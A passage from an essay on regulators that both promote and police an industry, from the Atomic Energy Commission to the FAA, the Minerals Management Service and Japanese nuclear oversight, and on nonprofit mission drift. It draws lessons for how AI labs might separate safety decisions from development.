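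The overall budget gives a less clear picture. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill to break up the AEC, put spending on regulation at $9 million in fiscal year 1969, or 3.8 percent of what the AEC spent on civilian reactor development and regulation together. By 1973 it had risen to $45 million, or 13.4 percent. The committee called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished" compared with the development side. However, building experimental reactors costs more than reviewing applications, so an equal split would be the wrong standard. The growing share also suggests that the AEC responded to criticism before Congress abolished it.

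### The core cooling hearings

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model of a reactor core. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break. The model core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and its design differed in other important ways. The tests therefore provided little evidence about whether a real system would fail, but they cast doubt on the calculations that engineers used to show it would work.

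The AEC tried to keep the results quiet while a task force studied them, and withheld information even from the Joint Committee. At the time, utilities facing power shortages wanted faster licences, opponents were contesting several plants, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder. In June 1971, before the task force had finished, the AEC issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate, so some plants would have to run at lower power. The limits were costly for the industry, and the regulatory staff had taken the tests seriously in setting them. But by moving quickly and quietly, the AEC gave outsiders reason to think it was protecting its licensing schedule.

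The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, attacked the interim rules as vague. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. The AEC then held public hearings, hoping to settle the question for all plants at once so that opponents could not raise it in every licensing case. The hearings began in early 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Testimony showed that the AEC's experts disagreed about the interim rules. The final rules included some small but important changes.

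Those changes fell well short of what the harshest critics wanted, and the hearings did not establish that existing reactors were dangerous. The hearings were useful mainly because they made internal disagreement public. Much like the opposed advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the critics had a reason to look for weaknesses that the AEC preferred to deal with quietly.

Historians disagree about how far the AEC neglected safety. Walker and Wellock point to conservative assumptions, high design standards and rules that the staff imposed over the industry's protests. In *Thomas R. Wellock. Safe Enough?*, a review of Wellock's later book, Hamblin (2023) is more critical, arguing that the AEC did little to set safety standards and often gave in to industry preferences. Both descriptions can be true, because designs varied widely and each application needed its own review. The breeder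 permit and the delayed experiment suggest that the AEC was most likely to give way when a safety question was unresolved and waiting for the answer would have delayed a favoured project.

### A separate director and a separate building

By the time of the hearings, the AEC had been trying for a decade to contain the conflict internally. In 1961 it put its regulatory staff under a separate director, who reported to the commissioners instead of to the general manager in charge of the agency's other operations. In 1963 it moved the regulatory staff to another building. A safety team that reports to a lab's board instead of to its head of product would have similar independence.

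The arrangement left the same five commissioners in charge of both development and regulation. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations, their development work outweighed their regulatory work many times over, so they needed a director to supervise regulation from day to day. The regulators also depended on the development side for knowledge. The development side managed the AEC's safety research, and outside contractors carried it out, mostly in AEC-owned laboratories. The regulatory staff had one laboratory, worth $1.7 million, while the AEC's technical facilities as a whole were worth $9.7 billion. This dependence explains why the regulators failed to stop the diversion of research money when they objected to it.

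The internal split did not persuade the public either. In 1971 the AEC proposed cutting the radiation that plants could release by a factor of about 100, after two scientists at a laboratory it funded warned that the existing limits could cause thousands of cancers. Most radiation specialists thought the warning was greatly exaggerated, and most plants already released less than 3 percent of what the rules allowed. Many critics were still unimpressed because they doubted that the AEC would enforce the new limits. A regulator that also promotes its industry can therefore be distrusted even when it makes a cautious decision.

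New leadership made some difference. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had made "a mockery" of a law requiring agencies to consider the environmental effects of their work. James Schlesinger, who became chairman soon afterwards, decided with the other commissioners not to appeal. He told industry leaders not to expect the AEC to fight their battles any longer, and said that its role was to be a referee for the public. But the next chairman could have reversed this approach, because the AEC's legal duty to promote nuclear power had not changed.

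The internal split did have one lasting benefit, which was to build up a regulatory staff. In the 1950s, the main argument against a separate regulator had been the shortage of qualified people. By 1974 the AEC's regulatory division employed 1,400 people, and Congress could build a new agency around them.

### The Energy Reorganization Act

Nixon's first plan for reorganizing energy policy, in 1971, would have left the AEC largely intact. His second, in June 1973, proposed moving the AEC's development work into a new agency for all kinds of energy research and leaving reactor licensing to a separate commission. In November, after Arab oil producers had imposed an embargo on the United States that autumn, Nixon asked Congress to act on the two agencies first and leave the more controversial parts of the plan for later.

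The administration's bill would have renamed the AEC and kept its regulatory division as it was. The Senate committee thought this was too weak. Its version let the heads of reactor safety, security and safety research report directly to the new commissioners, and gave the commission its own research managers, with guaranteed access to the development agency's laboratories. The committee considered this research capacity essential because the regulator would otherwise still rely on studies that the developers controlled. It also wanted companies to report safety defects, and the commission to tell the public about any abnormal event within five days of learning of it. The committee approved its bill 10–0.

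President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) opened on January 19, 1975, and ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

The AEC's conflict of interest was one of several reasons for the breakup. The Senate report first lists consolidating energy research and strengthening the regulation of nuclear power, then gives the separation of promotion from regulation as an "additional purpose". The oil crisis gave Congress a reason to hurry, and Nixon hoped a separate commission would license plants faster. Advocates of coal, solar and other energy sources also disliked having one technology dominate federal research. A history quoted by Atomic Insights, a blog, adds that Congress first had to weaken the Joint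 Committee, which had traditionally obstructed any reorganization that might slow nuclear power.

But the energy crisis cannot be the whole explanation, because the administration had proposed a separate licensing commission months before the embargo. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that different agencies should promote and regulate it. Critics hoped for stricter regulation, while the industry, tired of delays and lawsuits, hoped for quicker decisions that the public would accept. The Act is therefore weak evidence that the AEC had licensed unsafe reactors, and better evidence that the dual mandate had made the agency's safety assurances hard to believe, even for people who wanted more nuclear plants.

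### What separation achieved

The NRC started with mostly the same staff and powers as the AEC's regulatory division, so the main change was that nobody who could overrule the regulators now had a duty to develop reactors. One early decision suggests that this mattered. The AEC had commissioned a large study of reactor accidents, which concluded in 1975 that nuclear power was far less risky than fires, dam failures or air crashes. In January 1979, after critics argued that the data did not support this comparison, the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary, a step that would have been much harder for an agency that also had to promote nuclear power.

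Two months later, on March 28, 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced it to a trickle. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows the limits of structural separation. The AEC and the NRC had both concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, and neither had paid much attention to small failures made worse by human error. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson. An independent regulator can miss a danger as easily as one that also promotes the industry if both rely on the same mistaken picture of how accidents happen. But the plants running in 1979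 dated from the AEC's time, and the NRC had existed for only four years, so the accident is weak evidence of how separation works in the long run.

The NRC's next steps were somewhat more encouraging. It suspended new operating licences and issued none for full-power operation until August 1980. It tightened the training and testing of operators, stationed at least two inspectors at every site, and set up an office to study operating data from all plants. Over the following nine years, it licensed more than 40 reactors. The AEC might have made similar changes after such an accident, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the separation.

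Since then, the main complaint has been that the NRC is too cautious. A regulator whose only duty is safety is blamed for accidents but rarely for plants that are never built. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues) traces five decades of attempts to reform the NRC, including a "near-death experience" in the 1990s and the ADVANCE Act of 2024. Yet separation cannot be the only cause of slow licensing, since a utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition when the AEC still ran it. Utilities also stopped ordering new plants after 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident.

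The NRC's independence has also come under pressure from outside. In the early 1980s, the NRC and the Department of Energy survived attempts to dismantle them, according to Wellock and Boyle. In May 2025, President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC. In a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the order reduces the regulator's independence and puts long-established safety principles at risk. These include the assumption that even small doses of radiation carry some risk of harm, and the rule that plants should keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable.

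Guerra and Khlaaf partly blame AI companies, which want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028 and have begun investing in the companies that would supply it. A large conventional reactor produces about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. It is too early to say whether the order has made reactors less safe, but the episode points to a weakness in the 1974 breakup. Congress separated promotion from regulation, but the president still appoints the leaders of both agencies, and a president who wants reactors quickly can pressure the regulator.

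### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to discuss AI, along with objections to the comparison. Critics note that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, experts disagree about its risks, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that an imperfect comparison can still be useful, because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also informative. This is a reasonable defence of studying the AEC, but it leaves open which parts of its history apply to AI labs.

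Unlike AI labs, the AEC had legal power over other organizations. It could stop any company in the country from building a reactor, so its leniency lowered the standard for the whole industry, whereas a lenient lab directly lowers only its own. But the labs' position is worse in another respect, because they judge their own products, while the AEC mostly judged reactors that other companies had designed and paid for.

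In 1974 Congress transferred the AEC's power to license reactors, but AI labs have no such power to transfer. The closest equivalent would be an outside body with authority over every lab. Developers would still do their own safety work, just as the Senate committee's bill gave ERDA a senior official for environment and safety and let it keep researchers to work on the safety of new reactors. The AEC's history therefore supports taking the final decision about safety away from the people who build a technology, but gives no reason for them to stop doing safety research.

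A second difference is that the AEC had no profit motive, which probably makes its record more worrying for the labs. It was a public agency without shareholders, yet its officials still let development take priority because Congress, the White House and their own hopes for the technology all pushed them that way. A nonprofit lab could come under the same kind of pressure from governments, partners and its own researchers. The AEC's history is no guide to how much worse the problem becomes when staff own shares worth billions of dollars.

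The AEC's history offers a test of the common argument that companies will take care because an accident would ruin them. AEC officials knew that one bad accident could set the nuclear power industry back by years. This made them want reactors to be safe, but it did not make them wait for proof. They thought a serious accident was very unlikely, and they could see the delay that caution would cause.

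OpenAI and Anthropic are freer to stop than the AEC was. Congress had ordered the AEC to promote nuclear power, and the agency could not lawfully decide that the industry should not exist. The two labs chose to build AI, and both have said they would stop in some circumstances. They could keep that promise even if it required great sacrifice.

Competition affected the AEC as well. In 1953 Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" with the Soviet Union, but three years later he cast the only vote against the breeder permit. At home, General Electric and Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars by selling complete plants at fixed prices to win the market, and the resulting orders overwhelmed the AEC's reviewers. But the AEC could have slowed every American builder at once by withholding permits. A regulator with power over all AI labs could do the same, but no single lab can, and splitting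 one lab into a builder and a safety organization would not slow the race.

The last difference is how well anyone can measure the danger. AEC inspectors could easily compare the radiation leaving a plant with a fixed limit, and plants generally stayed far below it. The chance of a severe accident was much harder to estimate. The AEC's large study was the first serious attempt, but Guerra and Khlaaf note that it relied on uncertain data about equipment and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts. The conflict of interest caused most of its harm in judgements about severe accidents, where officials couldn't rely on simple measurements.

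Most of the important questions about advanced AI also belong in that second area. Nuclear engineers at least agreed that they had to prevent a core from melting, and they could build a small model to study how it might happen. AI researchers disagree about which failures are likely, and an AI model that behaves well in tests may behave differently in use. These problems strengthen the case for an independent regulator but also make its job harder, because a regulator can be independent and still not know what to look for.

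Hearings like the AEC's would also be too slow for AI. The AEC spent a year and a half on hearings about a single safety system, for reactors that took years to build and would run for decades. If hearings about an AI model took that long, developers would release several newer generations of models before the hearings ended.

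## Other agencies that promoted and policed an industry

The AEC was a single agency, so its history can't show how often a dual mandate leads to neglect of safety. In aviation, offshore oil and Japanese nuclear power, a government also both helped an industry and policed it, a disaster followed, and critics blamed the combination. Studies of many US agencies provide more reliable evidence. Agencies that combine regulation with other work perform worse on average, but only modestly, and the combination alone probably didn't cause the famous disasters.

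### The Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the job of regulating air travel in a way that promoted both its development and its safety. The FAA also had to promote, encourage and develop civil aviation in general, as Lunken explains in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*

On May 11, 1996, fire broke out on a ValuJet airliner soon after it left Miami. The plane crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Oxygen generators in the cargo hold probably caused the fire. According to the FAA's *A Historical Perspective*, the agency was already reviewing ValuJet when the plane crashed. It then inspected the airline more closely and found serious deficiencies, including in maintenance and in ValuJet's checks on its contractors' work. ValuJet stopped flying in June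 and got its operating certificate back at the end of August.

Critics said the FAA had let cost-cutting affect safety, and the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to look again at the dual mandate. Congress changed the law that October, in a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate". The section made safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce. It deleted the word "promoting" from a list of the FAA's aims, but kept "encouraging" and "developing" civil aviation and added new aviation technology to the things the agency should encourage.

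The U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Aviation Authorization Act of 1996* (1996), the report that accompanied the final bill, explains why the change was so small. The change was meant to address "any public perceptions that might exist" that promoting aviation could conflict with regulating its safety, without making "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions". The House had also voted to remove the promotional language from a second part of the law. The final version instead followed the Senate, which had kept the FAA's duty to encourage the development of aviation and added a duty to encourage its safety.

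The 1996 amendment is therefore a poor test of whether ending a dual mandate makes an industry safer. It may have helped FAA officials argue with airlines, since they could cite a law that put safety first. But the same people kept doing the same work, and they still relied on the industry for much of what they knew.

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX showed how much this reliance mattered. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software responded to false readings from a sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees authorized to act on the agency's behalf did much of the work. In a later settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how the software worked.

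By then, safety had been the FAA's highest legal priority for more than 20 years. But the agency still depended on Boeing, which knew its own aircraft best and had far more engineers, and new wording in the law could not change that. In 2020 Congress tried to address this dependence by tightening the FAA's control over company employees who certify aircraft on its behalf. Anyone who evaluates an AI model from outside the lab that built it will depend on that lab in a similar way.

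### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Department of the Interior, leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the income, and enforced safety rules on offshore rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig leased by BP, killed 11 workers and led to several million barrels of oil spilling into the Gulf of Mexico.

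About a month later, the Interior Department announced that it would break up the MMS. Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions", and President Obama complained of its "scandalously close relationship" with oil companies. By October 2011, one agency collected the revenue, another managed leasing and a third enforced safety, as Carrigan recounts in *Structured to Fail?*, a 2017 book about regulators with competing duties.

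This reform went much further than the FAA's because it separated the safety inspectors from the officials who wanted more drilling. It is hard to tell how well it worked. Spills of that size are so rare that even twenty years without one would be weak evidence, and drilling companies also had reason to be more careful after seeing what the accident did to BP.

### Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency

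Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) enforced safety at nuclear power plants, but it belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made. It found that the regulators and the plant's owner had known since 2006 that a tsunami could knock out the plant's electricity.

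Five months after the Fukushima accident, the Japanese government announced it would move nuclear regulation to the Environment Ministry. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012. In November 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault under the building. This was its first rejection under the stricter rules it introduced after the accident. The decision suggests the regulator is willing to refuse the industry, though almost any Japanese regulator would have become stricter after such an accident.

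The ministry that controlled NISA also promoted nuclear power, though NISA itself had no duty to do so. Similarly, the AEC had a separate director of regulation, but he still reported to commissioners who wanted more reactors. Of the three cases, NISA is the closest to an AI lab with a sincere safety team that reports to leaders who are also responsible for growth.

### Why disasters are a poor sample

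These cases and the AEC are not enough to show that dual mandates cause disasters, because cases chosen after a disaster include only agencies that failed. Researchers would also need to know how many agencies had a dual mandate but no disaster, and how many had a disaster without a dual mandate.

Carrigan (2012), in the dissertation that became *Structured to Fail?*, adds a psychological reason for caution about blaming disasters on dual mandates. People overestimate how common something is when examples are memorable, and the press covers a burning oil rig far more than an agency that does two jobs well. He also notes that a disaster and a dual mandate could occur together by chance.

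His data cover 49 US agencies that regulate something, and 38 of these also have another major duty. If the extra duty made no difference and disasters struck three of the 49 agencies at random, the probability that all three would have an extra duty would be 38/49 × 37/48 × 36/47, or about 46 percent. A list of three disasters under agencies with several duties is therefore close to what one would expect even if the extra duties did no harm.

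Hindsight can also mislead investigators about the cause of a failure. Before the spill, according to a review of Carrigan's book published by the Cato Institute, Obama and members of Congress had generally praised the MMS. Afterwards they blamed the accident partly on the agency's structure, which had not changed. Breaking up an agency also appeals to politicians because they can announce it quickly and the public can see it. The reforms show what politicians believed, or wanted voters to believe, but are poor evidence of what went wrong.

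Accidents under regulators that don't also promote the industry, such as Three Mile Island under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, get less attention. Neither that accident nor Fukushima shows how much it matters to separate promotion from regulation. To find out, researchers have to compare agencies without choosing them for their failures.

### How 144 agencies performed

Carrigan's dissertation makes such a comparison. Between 2002 and 2008, the White House budget office graded nearly every federal programme on its purpose, planning, management and results. Carrigan used only the results grade, which measured how far a programme had achieved its goals and made up half of its overall mark. He matched 1,062 programmes to the 144 agencies that ran them and gave each agency an average score from 0 to 100, with larger programmes counting for more.

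He then sorted the agencies by what they did. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission mainly regulates, the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't regulate at all, and the Fish and Wildlife Service does both regulatory and other work. He counted an agency as combined if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one non-regulatory programme.

| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
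|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Combines regulation with other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The combined agencies scored 9 points lower than all the others together. When Carrigan allowed for differences in budget and political leaning, the gap was 9.5 points, and it was the same size when he compared agencies within the same government department. That is about 20 percent of the average combined agency's score.

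The estimate's margin of error runs from about 2 to 17 points, so the true gap could be trivial or large. Whether an agency combines duties is also a weak guide to how well it performs, because scores varied widely within each group. If they roughly follow a bell curve, a combined agency picked at random would outscore a random agency from the other group about 37 percent of the time. Budget, political leaning and the combination of duties together explain only about 11 percent of the variation in scores.

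The grades came from President George W. Bush's budget office, which gave better ones to agencies with a conservative reputation. The difference between a department as liberal as Labor and one as conservative as Interior was about 11 points, more than the gap Carrigan was trying to measure. He adjusted for this, but it shows that the graders were not entirely neutral. The grades also measured progress towards an agency's stated goals, and an agency could meet all of those while overlooking the rare accident that matters most.

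It is also hard to know what caused the gap. Carrigan points out that if Congress tends to break up combined agencies that perform badly, the survivors will look better than combined agencies really are, so his estimate may be too low. The estimate could also be too high if Congress gives several duties to agencies whose work is unusually difficult, such as managing public land that ranchers, miners and conservationists all want to use. These agencies might score badly however Congress organized them. Comparing agencies within the same department removes some of this bias, but probably not all.

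### Both jobs suffered

Carrigan found no sign in the scores that combined agencies sacrifice regulation to their other work, which is the usual complaint about them. In these agencies, regulatory programmes averaged 49.0 and other programmes 48.2. Both were below the averages for agencies that did only one of the two kinds of work.

This doesn't fit the multitask problem very well, since that theory predicts that the task with measurable results will do better at the other's expense. But the score may be too crude to settle the matter, because agencies helped set the goals the budget office judged them on. A regulator under pressure from its industry could choose modest safety goals and meet them, and its neglect of safety would not appear in its score.

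Carrigan ran the same test on agencies that combined other types of programme, such as grants, loans or research, with different work. In five of six tests, he found no clear drop in performance. In the sixth, agencies that combined services provided directly by federal employees with other work scored 11 points lower. Doing several kinds of work therefore does not by itself explain why combined regulators performed worse.

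Confusion about priorities explains only a small part of the performance gap between combined agencies and the rest. In staff surveys from 2006 and 2008, 29 percent of employees at combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32 percent at agencies of the other two types. Agencies where more people strongly agreed also performed better. But when Carrigan took these answers into account, the gap shrank only from 9.5 points to 8.2, and when he compared agencies within the same department, the answers made no measurable difference.

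### Supporting and restraining the same target

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) found that federal agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting positions towards the same people or companies. When an agency had to both support and restrain the same target, its staff were less certain about its priorities, which helps explain why it performed worse.

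One of Carrigan's examples is the Social Security Administration. Its staff were used to helping people get their pensions. Then Congress also made the agency judge claims for disability benefits, and employees had to refuse people they would once have helped. Neither duty was unreasonable, but together they required the staff to be both advocates and sceptics. Carrigan writes that the change nearly tore apart an agency that had been working well.

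The FAA encouraged the same airlines and manufacturers that it inspected, and the MMS leased seabed to the companies whose rigs it policed. The MMS also collected payments from those companies, but making an oil company pay what it owes does not benefit the company. Of the three missions that Salazar called conflicting, leasing and safety were therefore the pair most likely to cause trouble.

Government bodies that both promote and test AI are the closest equivalent to these agencies, but AI labs face the conflict more directly. Carrigan's agencies support and restrain outsiders, whereas a lab has to restrain a product that it built and wants to sell. His finding adds to the case for separating the two jobs within a lab, although the chief executive would still have to answer for both.

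The effect is probably a different size at labs, where staff own shares and rivals can overtake them. But a lab can change its structure in a week, while an agency usually has to wait for Congress.

### What the dual mandate did at the MMS

In his book, Carrigan accepts his statistical finding that combined regulators perform worse on average, but argues that combining missions can still be better than separating them. He also challenges the view that competing missions explain the book's three main examples, which are the Gulf oil spill, Fukushima and the 2008 financial crisis. In the case of the financial crisis, critics blamed the US Federal Reserve for combining bank supervision with monetary policy.

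He tests the argument most thoroughly on the MMS. The staff who collected oil revenue and the staff who oversaw the rigs worked in separate divisions under separate directors, and only a few senior officials dealt with both. This counts against the popular explanation that an agency that depended on oil revenue could not be strict with oil companies. Carrigan and Poole (2015) add in *Structuring Regulators* that the fees the MMS used to cover part of its budget came from leases that were not yet producing oil, so if anything the agency stood to gain by making companies wait.

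The people responsible for leasing and safety, by contrast, worked closely together. Carrigan agrees that this made it possible for development to override safety, but he argues that politics was the main reason it did. Congress and much of the public wanted more domestic oil. According to the Cato Institute's review, Congress came close to abolishing the MMS in the 1990s, and after a 1995 law encouraged drilling in deep water, the agency could best protect itself by keeping the revenue coming in.

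This is a good argument against blaming the revenue collectors, but a weaker defence of the agency's overall structure. Political pressure worked partly because the MMS had a legal duty to lease seabed, so officials who gave in could say they were doing their job. An agency responsible only for safety would have faced the same pressure but had a better reason to resist.

The book and the statistics are consistent because they address different questions. An average gap between two groups of agencies doesn't show what went wrong at one of them, or that a combined agency would do better if Congress divided it. Suppose a typical agency scores 57, and a particular set of duties would score 48 under one agency but 44 under two because the two would keep getting in each other's way. The combined agency would score lower than a typical agency, but dividing it would lower the score further.

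The same dual mandate can lead to different results. Carrigan and Poole describe Sharon Gilad's research on a British and an Israeli financial regulator that each had to keep banks sound and protect their customers. Before the financial crisis, both came under political pressure to focus on customers. Israel's regulator resisted because it saw its main job as keeping banks sound. Britain's regulator wanted above all to be an innovative world leader in regulation, so it worked on new ways to protect customers and neglected the banks' risks. This left Britain more exposed when the crisis came.

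Two regulators are too few to prove much, but the comparison suggests that how an organization sees its purpose can matter as much as its formal duties. The British example is a warning for OpenAI and Anthropic, which also want to lead their field. An organization that cares most about leading can easily end up doing whatever its audience currently rewards.

### What combined agencies gain

An agency with two duties can use what it learns from one to do the other better. When Congress considered taking bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve in 2010, its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a predecessor, Paul Volcker, argued that both jobs would suffer. Supervising banks gave the Federal Reserve information it needed to set interest rates and to decide which banks to rescue with emergency loans, and its knowledge of the financial system made it a better supervisor.

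The critics replied that monetary policy took up most of the Federal Reserve's attention, and that it might go easy on struggling banks to hide its own mistakes. Congress compromised. It left supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a senior post responsible for it, and moved consumer protection to a new bureau that the Federal Reserve's board could not overrule. This kept monetary policy and supervision, the two duties that shared the most information, in one agency and moved out a duty that the agency had tended to neglect.

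The MMS also began as an attempt to fix problems caused by dividing work between agencies. Before 1982, two agencies shared leasing, regulation and revenue collection. Carrigan and Poole report that the agencies argued over who was responsible for what, duplicated each other's work and caused delays. Official reviews blamed their poor coordination for the loss of hundreds of millions of dollars in oil and gas revenue each year. Less than 30 years after combining this work in the MMS, the government divided it again to fix problems caused by combining it.

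Dividing an agency internally involves a similar tradeoff. Separating revenue and safety staff at the MMS reduced the conflict between them, but before the spill, reformers complained that it made the agency worse at collecting what oil companies owed. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) presents a general model of this choice, in which giving an organization several missions does harm by making its priorities less clear, but one organization can still do better than two if the tasks behind those missions need close coordination.

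Even a regulator with a single mission has to choose what to work on. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no industry to promote, yet it has traditionally put more effort into preventing workplace accidents than into reducing long-term risks to workers' health. Carrigan and Poole attribute this to accidents being easier to identify. This is the same multitask problem, except that both tasks concern safety. An independent AI safety body could make the same mistake by concentrating on the harms that are easiest to test for.

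Governments have also kept several duties within one agency while giving an outside body a say. For example, before a US federal agency does something that might harm an endangered species, it has to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service, which gives an opinion on the likely damage. The agency keeps its expertise and its other duties, but it can't overlook the duty it finds least convenient.

Combining safety work with building AI helps most when the safety work depends on knowledge that only the builders have. A safety researcher inside the lab can ask the engineers about a model's odd behaviour the same day. An outside body would hear of it later, if at all, and might get an account that the lab had made look better, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX software. This is a good reason to keep safety researchers inside labs but, as with the AEC, a much weaker reason to give the builders the final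 say.

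## Research on mission drift in nonprofits and social enterprises

OpenAI and Anthropic need money from investors and customers, unlike government agencies, which are funded by legislatures. In this respect the two labs are more like nonprofits that charge for their services and social enterprises, which sell something to pay for a social purpose. Researchers have long asked whether such organizations suffer from mission drift, a gradual shift in conduct away from the stated purpose, often towards revenue. The causes are well understood and there are some vivid examples, but the larger statistical studies have found less drift than critics expected.

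### Why nonprofits exist

*Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* recounts the leading economic theory of nonprofits, which the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed in 1980. It starts from what Hansmann called contract failure, which arises when buyers cannot judge what they are paying for. Someone who pays a charity to feed people abroad cannot see whether the food arrives, and a family may not know how a nursing home treats a relative at night. A business could cut quality and pass the savings on to its owners. The people who run a nonprofit are not allowed to share out its profits, so they gain less from cheating and buyers have more reason to trust them.

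A nonprofit is a sensible form for an AI lab because few people outside the lab can judge how safe its models are, and many of the people an accident would harm are not its customers.

*The Pitfalls of Profits*, a 2004 article by the economist Burton Weisbrod in Stanford Social Innovation Review, reviews some evidence that nonprofits behave better than for-profits when quality is hard to see. Among kidney dialysis centres, where the US government pays for treatment at both kinds, nonprofits generally give longer sessions, which clean the blood better. Significantly fewer of their patients die, even after researchers adjust for how ill the patients were. In a 1984 comparison of nursing homes, for-profit homes gave more than four times as many sedatives as church-run ones, although their patients had been about equally ill on arrival. Sedated patients are cheaper to look after. But these studies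 compare organizations that already differed, so they cannot show what happens when a nonprofit becomes more commercial.

Hansmann's theory also has critics. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits, and that it is a mistake to compare what their managers would personally gain from cheating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) points out that most dental practices are for-profit, although few patients can judge a dentist's work. It proposes that nonprofits succeed partly because of their purpose. If so, a nonprofit whose staff stopped believing in its purpose would lose much of its advantage while keeping its legal form.

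### Dependence on customers and funders

Organizations tend to do what the people who pay them want. Weisbrod's main example is the YMCA, a charity that runs gyms across the United States and took in $4.1 billion in 2001. It had expanded into wealthy neighbourhoods, and critics accused it of abandoning the poor ones it traditionally served. Weisbrod thinks it would probably not have expanded there if donations and grants had covered all its costs. The YMCA replied that its mission was to serve people of all incomes, and that its upscale branches often subsidized memberships for poorer families.

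Funders can have the same effect as customers. In 1998 the drug company Novartis agreed to pay the University of California, Berkeley, $25 million for biotechnology research. In return it got seats on the committee that reviewed the plant biology department's research and the right to bid first on the department's discoveries, including some that taxpayers had funded. Critics expected the money to distort what the department studied, but a Michigan State University team that investigated for two years found no evidence that it had. The team still advised universities to avoid such deals, partly because the dispute over this one had damaged relations among the faculty and created a possible conflict of interest in a critic's tenure review.

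Commercial commitments can also be expensive to undo. In 1997 the American Medical Association agreed to endorse Sunbeam's heating pads and humidifiers. More than 2,700 members quit in protest. Sunbeam later sued for breach of contract, and the association paid more than $10 million to settle.

Weisbrod argues that nonprofits should generally avoid commerce, but Anderson (2005), in *Mission-Driven Social Enterprise*, defends earning money in ways that serve the mission. They disagree partly about which activities to count, since a museum that rents out its dinosaur hall for exercise classes differs from a lender whose loans are its charitable work.

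In *Anchors Aweigh*, Grimes, Williams and Zhao predict that mission drift, in which an organization changes the core of what it does, is most likely when the organization has either very little spare money or a great deal. Organizations with little must please their funders, while those with a great deal can afford their managers' pet projects. The paper does not test this theory. Its example of drift with plentiful money is AOL, an internet company that used its soaring share price to buy Time Warner for $165 billion. A frontier lab could face both pressures at once, since it may hold billions of dollars and still need investors to pay for its next round of computing.

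### Hiring at two Bolivian lenders

New employees can change an organization's priorities even if its leaders do not. The best-known study of this concerns microfinance, the business of making very small loans to people ordinary banks turn away. In 1992 a Bolivian nonprofit called PRODEM turned its lending operation into a shareholder-owned bank, BancoSol. Another Bolivian nonprofit set up a similar company, Caja Los Andes, a few years later. Battilana and Dorado compared the two in *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010).

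Both lenders needed loan officers who could assess risk and understand poor clients, but hardly anyone had experience in both finance and social work. BancoSol hired people from each field and tried to unite them around the mission. Instead, the two groups fell into disputes about how to lend, which became serious enough to hold the bank back.

Los Andes mostly hired recent graduates with little or no work experience and trained them itself. The training emphasized making sound loans and getting them repaid promptly more than the company's ultimate purpose. Because its employees had no earlier profession to defend, Los Andes avoided the worst of BancoSol's conflict. Battilana and Dorado conclude that a company with two aims needs a common identity that balances them, and that early hiring and socialization policies are crucial to creating one.

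The study cannot prove a general rule because it compared only two companies, which differed in more than their hiring. It is also better evidence about how to keep a company from splitting into factions than about how to prevent mission drift. Employees trained to value efficiency could drift from the mission together without anyone objecting. BancoSol's disputes were damaging, but they meant that some of its staff would notice if the bank neglected either aim.

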